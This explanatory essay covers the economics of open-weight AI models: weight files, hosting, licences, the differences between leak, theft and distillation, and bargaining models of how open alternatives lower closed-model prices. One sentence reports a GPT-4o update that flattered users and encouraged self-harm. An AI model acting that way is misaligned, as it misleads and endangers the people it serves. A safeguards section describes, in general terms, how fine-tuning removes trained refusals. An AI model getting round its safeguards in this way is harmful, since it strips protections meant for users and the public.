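# Open-weight AI models, customer bargaining power and the theft of model weights

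## What model weights are and how they leave a developer's hands

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are available for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and some American companies publish the weights of leading models. People disagree about how this affects the market. A customer who can run a good model elsewhere has less to fear from its supplier, because it can leave if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the product. But the maker of a model that anyone can run cannot see who uses it, stop them or take it back. Closed models raise the same worry, because somebody might leak, steal or imitate their weights. These acts need to be distinguished, because they differ in who agreed to them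 and who gains.

### Weights and tokens

A large language model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. Developers train the network by giving it examples, checking its output and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, partly so that it will refuse dangerous requests. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as files of numbers, and anyone who copies those files gets the result of that spending without repeating it. RAND (2024),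 an American research organisation, focused its study of advanced AI theft on the weights rather than on AI companies' systems in general.

The model card for *Kimi K3*, a model Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights. Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit numbers, so at half a byte each the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) because Moonshot keeps some of the numbers at higher precision. That fits on an ordinary external disk, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours.

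Running the model is much harder than storing it. K3 contains 896 sub-networks and selects 16 of them for each step, so it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. But all of its parameters have to be in fast memory because the selection keeps changing. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the B200, which has less memory. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 older H100 chips at a cost of $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone uses the model.

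Most customers therefore rent, and they pay by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or part of one. According to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, sellers charge for the tokens a customer sends, those the model writes back, and any "reasoning" tokens it produces before answering. Written tokens cost more than sent ones because the model generates them one step at a time. Sellers steeply discount text that many requests share, such as a standing set of instructions. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists prices for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol of $5 per million tokens sent and $30 per million written. At those prices, a 10,000-token contract costs five cents to send, and a 1,000-token summary of it costs three cents.

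But a low price per token does not guarantee a low total cost. Taboga reports that K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model.

### What a holder of the weights can do, and what is still missing

Someone who has the weights and the hardware can run the model without dealing with its developer, copy it for others, and adapt it by further training, known as fine-tuning. They can also remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, distinguish two kinds of safeguard. Filters that screen questions and answers are programs outside the model, and a holder can leave them switched off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take some work to remove, but people do it routinely, and thousands of published text models are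 versions that someone fine-tuned to remove them. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make removing them laborious.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened with harmless data, and the original developer has no way of knowing when it occurs. The safety group Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. The framework also argues that the risk of misuse is limited mostly to well-resourced actors, because the largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain.

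The same need limits honest customers. Besides chips, they need software that can run the particular model, which may not exist yet for a new design. To support K3, the vLLM team had to rework how its program stores and reuses earlier text, and on release day the only ready-made packages it could offer were built partly on unfinished components. Taboga recounts that Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and had to pause new subscriptions.

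A developer can replace a faulty closed model for all its users, but it cannot replace the copies of an open-weight model that customers hold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version for everyone. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year, which Casper and colleagues record as having over three million downloads a month. Customers who hold a model's weights can keep using it without the supplier changing or withdrawing it, but they get repairs only if they install a new version themselves.

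### From developer to customer

Demirer and colleagues divide the companies that trade in tokens into several kinds. Developers train models. Hosting providers run models on their own hardware and sell access. Marketplaces give a customer one connection to hundreds of models and many hosts. OpenRouter, the largest marketplace, charges a fee of 5.5% on the credits a customer buys. Some firms do more than one of these jobs. Google, for example, both trains and hosts models.

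The developer of a closed model decides who may host it. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and, more recently, Microsoft. Any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model if it meets the licence terms. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving mainly open models. Some of those models had more than 20 competing hosts.

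The chain can be longer still. In March 2026 Moonshot confirmed that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 further on servers run by a hosting company, Fireworks, under a commercial agreement.

Most open-weight models are not "open source", though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has a definition that requires more than weights. As reproduced in *OSI AI* (2024), it also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" one. Most publishers of weights provide neither the training code nor the data. Weights alone still give a customer some bargaining power, because a bank that wants to stop paying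 a supplier needs a model it can run, and weights are enough for that. But the bank cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it, so it still depends on somebody for the next version.

The licence more directly affects what a customer can buy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows nearly any use. GeekWire noted that any cloud company could therefore offer these two models, although Microsoft held exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's other models at the time. Other developers attach conditions aimed at large commercial users. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users and forbids using Llama to train competing models.

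K3's licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page prints in full, is worth going through because it treats hosts and customers so differently:

- A business that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".
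- Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model internally and gives no third party access to the model or its outputs.

A product that only uses the model within a feature does not count as selling access, so its maker has to display the name at most. But according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the $20 million threshold is so low that it catches almost every cloud platform that resells models. The licence therefore barely restricts a customer with its own servers, while a customer too small to fill an eight-chip server has to buy from a host that probably needs Moonshot's agreement. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on the day of release, most of them at exactly Moonshot's own price. Either the agreements or the cost of the hardware may explain the matching prices.

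Mistral has also moved toward stricter licensing. Microsoft advertised Mistral Large 3 as carrying an Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It is unclear how binding such terms are, since some lawyers doubt that copyright covers weights.

### Release, leak, theft and distillation

A release is a developer's intentional publication of weights. A leak happens when someone with permission to hold weights shares them without permission. Weight theft happens when someone takes weights they had no permission to hold. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to another company's model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without obtaining the other model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who improved already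 capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated this way. Because distillation needs an existing model to learn from, it cannot by itself produce abilities beyond those of the best model, but it spreads abilities quickly, including those of closed models.

| Route | Who consented | What the recipient gets | Can anyone undo it? | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | The full weights, a licence, and usually the means to run them | No | Control over use, and the sole power to decide who hosts the model |
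| Leak | The developer agreed that the leaker could hold the weights, and to nothing further | The full weights, without a licence | No, once strangers have copies | The same, and also the choice of whether and when to publish |
| Theft | Nobody | Whatever the thief managed to copy, without a licence | Only by recovering every copy | Its exclusive hold on the model, at least as against the thief |
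| Distillation | Depends on the terms of the model that supplied the answers | A different model with some of the original's abilities | The developer can cut off further answers but cannot recall the new model | Part of its lead; it keeps its weights |

Permission to distil can vary even for one developer's models. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the models' outputs to train anything that competes with them, but the public licence for Kimi K3 has no such clause.

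As a qualification to the column on undoing, sites that store models can delete a file, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues note that, as a result, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. This gives a cautious developer a reason to wait that is unrelated to revenue.

The routes also differ in how they affect customers, which people tend to overlook when they treat all uncontrolled weights alike. A release gives a new alternative to every customer with the means to use it. A government that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, in which case no customer's position improves. Anyone may be able to get leaked weights, but a company with a legal department is unlikely to build a product on them. Distillation helps customers only if the new model's developer sells or publishes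 it.

Suppose a developer supplies a closed model to a bank, under a contract that lets the bank run it on its own servers, and a bank employee posts the weights online. If handling the weights was part of the employee's job, this is a leak. If the employee worked in another department and used a colleague's password to get the files, it is theft. An outsider who broke into the bank's servers and took the weights would also be a thief, even though the developer's own systems were not breached. The distinction depends on whether the person who first took the weights outside the authorised group had permission to hold them. Later downloads do not make the model open-weight, because nobody entitled to permit them has done so. If the bank had been running an unmodified copy of K3, the employee would have taken nothing from Moonshot, because its licence lets anyone pass the weights on.

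An open-weight model trained partly on a closed model's answers is harder to classify, because its developer both distilled someone else's model and released its own. The closed model's weights stayed with its developer, so this is neither a leak nor a theft of weights, though that developer may have other grounds for complaint. Customers who download the new model have its publisher's permission. The release still leaves the closed model's developer worse off than distillation alone would have, because blocking the accounts that collected the answers no longer helps once the resulting model is public.

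The word "partly" is also imprecise. Chatbot text is now all over the web, so a developer who gathers web pages will collect some without trying. "Distillation" is therefore a useful term only where the developer collected the answers on purpose. Even then, the answers' share of the training data is a poor guide to how much ability the model gained from them, if a thousand well-chosen examples can make a noticeable difference.

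## Why an open-weight alternative should strengthen the customer

Supporters of open weights argue in public that customers gain from having somewhere else to go. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, cite a letter of July 2026 in which model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations said that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. The argument is most interesting when it covers customers who never use an open model at all. In that form it has four premises and a conclusion:

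- Premise 1: Some open-weight model is close enough in quality to the closed one for the customer's work.
- Premise 2: Rival hosts sell that model at close to what it costs them to run.
- Premise 3: The customer can move to it at a reasonable cost.
- Premise 4: Nobody can withdraw it.
- Conclusion: Developers of closed models must offer better terms, even to customers who stay.

### Objections to each step

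On the first premise, Taboga judges that the best open models remain close to the best closed ones and match them on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. But customers care about performance on their own tasks, and a law firm for which one missed clause costs more than a year of tokens may not accept a slightly weaker model as a substitute. Improving a model's quality can also undermine the second premise. Taboga finds that Kimi K3 reached the frontier and that Moonshot priced it accordingly, so it had no clear economic advantage over its closed rivals once he accounted for its speed and token use.

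Most open models are cheap to host, generally costing less than a tenth as much per token as frontier models, according to Alderson's blog essay *Open weights are quietly closing up*. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports live measurements in which the same model differed between hosts in quality, delay, availability and price. Which hosts were good enough depended on the task and changed over time. The paper proposes a program that keeps testing hosts on each task. On live traffic, the program moved requests from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed. Somebody has to do this testing, though, and for a small customer it may use up much of the savings.

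The third premise concerns moving to another supplier, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several things that make this difficult. Developers use their own formats for letting a model call outside programs, and they store a customer's past sessions in their own memory services. The survey also lists discounts on repeated text, which at Anthropic cut the input price by nine tenths. These discounts seem to be a weaker tie than the others, since a new host can process the same text again on the first request. Stored memory and program connections take real work to move. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, reduces that work, although the applications that use it still handle logins and the choice of model in their own ways.

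The fourth premise is true of copies that people already hold. It is less useful than it sounds, because a model that nobody can withdraw can still fall behind, and having it gives customers no right to newer models. Alderson points out that Meta has not released the weights of its newer Muse Spark models and that Alibaba increasingly offers models first, or only, through its own paid service.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* asserts that an open release caps what closed developers can charge for a given quality, even if no customer switches to it, and mentions industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese developers since early 2025. One objection is that a supplier can ignore an alternative if it expects the customer never to choose it. Which view is right depends on how the supplier and customer arrive at a price, and economists disagree about that.

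### From the alternative to the price

Suppose a closed model is worth 10 to a customer over a year and costs its developer 2 to serve. A deal creates a gain of 8, and any price between 2 and 10 leaves both sides better off than no deal. The customer's outside option, *o*, is what it would get if the negotiation failed. On the simplest theory, named after the mathematician John Nash, each side first counts what it could get without the other, and the two then split the remaining gain equally. At a price *p* the customer gains 10 − *p* − *o* from the deal and the developer gains *p* − 2. Setting these equal gives:

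*p* = (10 + 2 − *o*)/2

With no alternative, *o* is 0 and the price is 6. Now add an open model that is worth 8 to the customer, costs 1 to buy from a host, and costs 1 to switch to. The outside option becomes 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, and the price of the closed model falls to 3. The customer stays with the closed model and pays half as much. If switching costs 4, the outside option is 3 and the price is 4.5. (All of these amounts cover one year. A migration that costs 4 once and lasts for four years should count as 1.)

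Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that this way of using outside options is naive. In their analysis, an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would prefer to take it. Economists call this the outside option principle. With no alternative, the customer in the example gets 4, which is half the gain. If its best alternative is worth 3, a threat to leave is not credible because leaving would make it worse off, so the developer ignores the threat and the price stays at 6. If the alternative is worth 6, the customer would leave unless the developer gave it 6. The developer has no reason to give more, since a customer who is getting 6 has nothing to gain by leaving. The price is therefore 10 − 6 = 4.

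The two theories also differ about what happens as an open model ages. Suppose the closed model improves until it is worth 14, while the open one is still worth 8 and still costs 1 to switch to. Under the equal-split formula the price is (14 + 2 − 6)/2 = 5, compared with 8 if there were no alternative, so the old open model still saves the customer 3. Under the outside option principle, the customer gets half of the new gain, which is 6. The alternative also offers 6, so the price is 8 and the open model no longer lowers it. A customer who believes the outside option principle should therefore care a lot about whether developers keep releasing new weights.

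Which theory fits may depend on what the customer can do while negotiating. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses the sale of a house to distinguish two kinds of alternative. The seller can live in the house while she bargains with a buyer, so the value of living there is an "inside option". She can collect another buyer's money only by ending the first negotiation, so that offer is an "outside option". The equal-split formula roughly suits inside options, and the principle that Binmore and colleagues defended suits outside options.

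An open model can be either kind of option. It is an outside option for a company that has built everything around one closed model and would have to rebuild it all to leave. It is much closer to an inside option for a company that already sends part of its work to an open model, because that company can send more during the talks and return afterwards. Customers therefore have a reason to prepare a move that they do not expect to make. In the example, once a customer has paid the switching cost, the open model is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to it and the equal-split price is 2.5. If switching costs 1, paying in advance lowers the price from 4 to 2.5, which more than covers the cost within a year. If it costs 4, the price falls from 6 to 2.5, and the preparation pays for itself in the second year.

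Each theory has some experimental support. Binmore and colleagues had students at the London School of Economics bargain with each other, and the outside option principle predicted the results better than the equal-split formula. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied more of the conditions in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* and found that the data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

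The principle does not always hold in theory either. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller facing two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. The principle predicts a single price, which is half of the higher value or all of the lower value, whichever is greater. They show that rational players could also settle on any price from half of the higher value up to all of it. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, finds that when an outside option is nearly as good as the best possible deal, the side that holds it may get significantly less than it would have without the option. Most of this work supports only the weaker claim that a good alternative usually helps and a poor one may have no effect, so 3 or 4 should not be treated as a forecast.

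### Customers who do not negotiate

Many customers don't bargain and simply accept or reject a listed price. In that case, a developer that knew a customer's outside option could charge up to 10 − *o*, the most the customer would pay before leaving.

| Situation | Outside option | Price if the gain is split equally | Price under the outside option principle | Highest take-it-or-leave-it price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
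| No alternative | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Open model, switching costs 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Open model, switching costs 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 |

In the last column, the weak alternative lowers the price by 3, though it had no effect under the outside option principle. A customer with no bargaining power is protected only by its ability to leave, so any improvement in the alternative lowers the price by the full amount of that improvement.

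But a published price is the same for everyone, and some customers can switch more easily than others. Suppose those who could move easily would pay at most 4, while the rest would pay up to 7. At a price of 4, the developer keeps everybody and earns 2 on each. At 7, it loses the first group and earns 5 on each of the rest. The higher price is more profitable whenever the second group makes up more than 40% of customers. The customers who stay then get less protection than the argument implies, because the ones who might have held the price down have left. Private discounts have a similar effect, since a developer can charge 4 to customers who threaten to leave and 7 to the others.

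Large buyers are in a different position because they can negotiate, as health insurers do with hospitals. *Equilibrium Provider Networks* (Ho and Lee, 2019) presents a bargaining model in which an insurer can threaten to replace one hospital with another. In simulations using data from California, insurers that could exclude hospitals negotiated substantially lower rates, and a rule against exclusion raised prices and premiums. This evidence comes from simulations of another industry, but it suggests that a credible replacement can save money for a buyer big enough to negotiate.

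Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies a related kind of bargaining to AI. One closed developer sells to several competing firms, and each firm negotiates its own fee. If an open-weight model becomes available, the firms' outside options improve and their fees fall. The developer's spending on safety training does not change in this model, because the developer still receives the same share of whatever value the extra training adds. (Tsoy is concerned with routine errors such as bad advice, and leaves catastrophic risks out.)

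This result is reassuring, but it assumes that the developer stays in business. When the price in the example falls from 6 to 3, the margin over serving costs falls from 4 to 1, and the developer has to pay for training the model out of that margin. Tsoy runs into the same problem when several closed developers compete. If customers could switch between them freely, the developers would undercut each other until none earned anything, so he has to add some obstacle to switching. That obstacle weakens the customer's position, but it also helps keep the developers solvent.

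### Contestable markets and second sources

Alderson bases his case for open weights on the theory of contestable markets, which holds that the mere threat of a rival can make even a sole seller charge competitive prices, provided the rival could enter quickly, take its customers and leave again without losing much. Alderson expects that if the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would switch to open models.

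He also admits that the theory fits imperfectly, because it assumes that entrants have almost no costs they cannot recover, and training a frontier model involves many. Hosting comes fairly close to meeting that assumption once the weights are public, because a host that rents chips can download a model one month and drop it the next. Open weights therefore make the market contestable only up to the quality of the best released model. In the example, hosts can compete to supply a model worth 8, but nobody can cheaply enter the market to supply the other 2.

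Alderson compares open models to generic drugs. When generics appear, drug companies cut the prices of their older products and develop new treatments to stay ahead. The comparison explains why prices for older abilities might collapse while prices at the frontier hold up. But it is too generous to open weights, because a patent expires on a date known in advance, while no developer has to publish its next model.

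A developer can also gain by creating competition for itself. Buyers of industrial parts often want a second manufacturer, so that the first cannot exploit them once they have designed a product around the part. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows when a monopolist would agree to this. In the paper's model, customers must spend money to set up the monopolist's new product. The monopolist would like to promise low prices in later years, but customers expect it to charge more once they have paid for the set-up, so they hold back from buying. The monopolist therefore earns more by committing in advance to let competitors in later if the set-up costs are large, but can typically do just as well without any commitment if they are small.

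For example, using the same numbers as before, suppose a customer will use the model for two years but must first spend 9 on building it into its products. If it expects to pay 6 each year, it would gain 4 a year, or 8 in total, which does not cover the 9. It therefore never starts, and the developer earns nothing. Now suppose the developer commits to publishing the weights after a year, and competing hosts then push the price down to the serving cost of 2. The customer gains 4 in the first year and 8 in the second, which is 3 more than it spent on building, and the developer earns 4.

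A contract that fixed the price for two years could serve the same purpose, but customers worry about more than price. Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, considered sellers who can commit to a price in a contract but not to quality. Buyers do not believe a single supplier's promise of good quality, because the supplier could let quality slip later. If it licenses competitors, they all have to compete on quality, so buyers believe the promise and demand rises. This seems relevant to AI services, whose speed, reliability and behaviour are hard to specify fully in a contract. If several hosts run the same weights, a customer can leave one that lets its service get worse.

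A second source protects customers only for the product it covers. The release of gpt-oss gives customers who build on OpenAI's closed flagship models a weaker model to fall back on, but no commitment about the flagship models themselves.

### Why developers give weights away

The customer's bargaining position depends on a steady supply of new open models, so it matters why anyone pays to train them. Probably the best-known motive is to make a complement cheaper, meaning something customers use together with the product the company sells. Suppose a customer will pay 10 for an AI service that needs both a model and computing power. If the model costs 6, the customer has at most 4 left for computing. If the model is free, a company that sells computing can charge more or find more buyers. Alibaba is in roughly this position. It releases its Qwen models and charges for running them in its own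 cloud. In 2024, when Meta was still releasing its leading Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the related reason that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business.

Other motives concern the size of the market. Economides (1995), in *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter*, studied products that buyers value more when they expect high sales. If that effect is strong enough, the leading seller gains by inviting competitors in and licensing its technology to them for free. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that some AI companies release models to win early adoption, and that Chinese companies may use openness to compete despite trade restrictions. It also observes that some major companies release only lightweight models. Customers who want the newest optimisations and large-scale computing must still buy them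 from the company's own platform. Public money may also play a part. Taboga describes Chinese support through state-guided investment funds, public computing facilities, and vouchers that lower the cost of computing power and data.

However, a developer that opens a model gives up revenue. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, describes the decision as a trade-off between immediate income and faster technological progress with the help of outsiders. Habibi finds that for-profit organisations are 14–18% less likely than others to open a model.

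Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model the trade-off as a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts its model. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue, and the developer then chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more open developer collects less of the share it bargained for and depends more on indirect rewards such as reputation, but it passes the cost of running the model on to users. Without regulation, a developer whose model starts out strong generally keeps it closed, because the model will earn plenty without a specialist's improvements. A developer with a weak model opens it at least partly, since few customers would pay the full cost of a closed version. Qiu and colleagues note that this matches the practice of companies such as Google, which releases weaker open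 models alongside stronger closed ones.

If this is right, developers' incentives constantly work against the first premise of the customer's argument. An open model helps customers most when it is close to the frontier, which is also when its developer has most to gain from closing it. Developers do sometimes publish very strong models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but K3's licence terms for large hosts gave Moonshot a way to collect some of the revenue.

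### Openness as a strategy for keeping customers

Xu and colleagues ask how an established developer would choose its price and openness together if it knew a competitor was coming. By openness they mean everything a developer makes available that helps others adapt its model, including documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. In the first period of their economic model, the established developer sets a level of openness and a high or low fee per unit of use. A company they call the deployer builds an application on the developer's AI model and decides how much effort to put into adapting it. In the second period, an entrant offers another AI model at the low fee, and the deployer picks one of the two.

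What happened in the first period affects this choice in two opposite ways. If the established developer was open, its published tools and information make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt too. But the deployer has also learned how to work with the first model, and in the basic version of the theory that experience is useless with any other. Write η for first-period openness, *Q* for the deployer's first-period effort (which also equals the amount of use), and *k* for how much each unit of use teaches it. When the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

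*kQ* ≥ η

The customer stays with the old model if what it has learned about that model is worth at least as much as the help that the old model's openness gives to the new one. Losing that knowledge is a switching cost that no one charges and that grows as the customer's staff gain experience.

The developer has three strategies worth considering. In "Harvest" it charges the high fee, is fully open, and lets the deployer leave. In "Defend" it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. In "Dominate" it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, which then lets the developer be fairly open without losing the deployer. The table applies the formulas to values Xu and colleagues use for their charts, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

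| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's effort, first then second period | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1, then 14.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7, then 7.5 | Established developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4, then 13.6 | Established developer |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. The deployer does worst in the middle row, where it pays the high fee in the first period, gets little help adapting the model, and still does not leave.

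Under Defend, a government could fix this by requiring full openness, because the fee stays the same and adapting either model becomes cheaper. Under Dominate, the rule can backfire. The developer had kept its fee low only because it expected to keep the customer. With full openness it no longer can, so it switches to Harvest and raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. With *k* at 0.26, first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, the sum of all the companies' profits and the users' benefit, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call such a case an "openness trap".

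On these numbers, the trap can occur, but only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range that the model allows. It can disappear if the deployer's experience is partly useful with other models, as one would expect of good test questions and tidy data. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models start out equally capable and that the entrant always charges the low fee, which amounts to assuming something like the first two premises. Their trap arises when an established developer is forced to open its own model, so it gives no reason to think that customers lose when another company publishes a competing one.

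The same price response can cause a subsidy to increase what the deployer pays. If a government covers part of the deployer's fee, a developer that was following Dominate may now find the high fee worth charging. With a low fee of 0.8, a high fee of 2.5 and a subsidy of 0.5 per unit, the deployer's own first-period payment rises from 0.8 to 2.0 per unit.

### Do releases pay for themselves?

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate what developers get from openness. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its licence and how much its developer disclosed about its data. They measured adoption by counting the new models that other people built on each one every month.

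Models that were more open attracted more of this activity, but the effect shrank as quality rose. On Jamison and Yu's quality scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the estimated benefit disappears at about 0.43. The median model in the sample scored 0.17 and the best scored 0.58, so the developers of the strongest models had little or nothing to gain in immediate adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that this may be because few people can run such large models themselves. They also found that having a hundred more outside developers build on a model was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in its successor, though that estimate is statistically weak and comes from only 62 pairs of models.

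Their main conclusion is that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers have to recover the rest later, by learning from what outsiders do and building better models that attract more users. Only Qwen had a clearly measurable short-term return of its own.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the figure of one half needs caution. Jamison and Yu inferred the cost of openness rather than observing it in company accounts. They assumed that developers had chosen their level of openness sensibly and that each adopter was worth 2.5 units of immediate revenue. When they then estimated the revenue per adopter from the data, they got about 0.03. They tried feeding this estimate back into the first step and repeating the process, but the calculation was unstable. They likewise set the long-term benefit at whatever value makes the observed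 choices look rational, so a model released by mistake or for prestige would count as a long-term investment in their results. The sample also leaves out closed models, whose prices the customer is trying to bring down.

If most of the return does lie in the future, the supply of open models depends on developers' expectations, which can change faster than customers can rebuild their software. A developer that stops believing in the later payoff, or that gets close enough to the frontier to earn good money from a closed service, has good reason to withhold the weights of its next model. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but it released no weights for Muse Spark when it introduced that model in April 2026.

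## What prices, spending and switching show

### How far behind open models are

After Meta's withdrawal, customers still had strong open models because Chinese developers kept publishing them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap of 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, and it reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

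How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model that scored as well as each record-setting open one. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The gap had been almost ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. But *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The longer figure is probably the better guide for customers, since developers have not seen their work in advance either. In cyber capabilities, a British government institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*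 (2026).

A lag of a few months matters a lot to some customers and hardly at all to others. Sorting support requests does not get harder every year, so once an open model can do it well, the customer no longer needs the best model available. A company that sells a coding assistant competes with others that do use the best model, so relying on an open model would always leave it some months behind. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while costs fall dramatically on any task that a permissively licensed open model can do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation.

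Most use of OpenRouter goes to models that score well below the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, nine tenths of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less on tests, while the best model scored over 0.7. Weighted by tokens, the average score was 0.51 for models used for programming and 0.32 for those used for translation. As far as tests can measure, open models were therefore good enough for much of this work.

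### Large discounts and small market shares

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter in December 2025, adjusting for each model's test score, the length of text it could handle and whether it produced reasoning tokens. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91% depending on which other adjustments they made.

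Yet customers sent most of their tokens to closed models. In the same data, the open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. (The paper's introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, which contradicts the August figure.) Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap model for programmers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who had access to OpenRouter's own request records, put the open share at about a third in late 2025.

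*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 by multiplying daily use by price. Closed models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token, and their average score on a test of graduate-level science was 90% of the closed models' average. Among models with similar prices and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open ones got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones.

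These three studies agree partly because they all describe the same marketplace, OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market, and its customers are mostly young companies that build applications. Its data exclude companies that run open models on their own servers, so they understate how popular open models are. They also exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which has the opposite effect. Nagle and Yue think that people who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are more willing than most to try open ones, so the wider market probably used open models even less than OpenRouter's customers did. That seems plausible for purchased tokens, but the reasoning doesn't apply to companies that run models on their own hardware.

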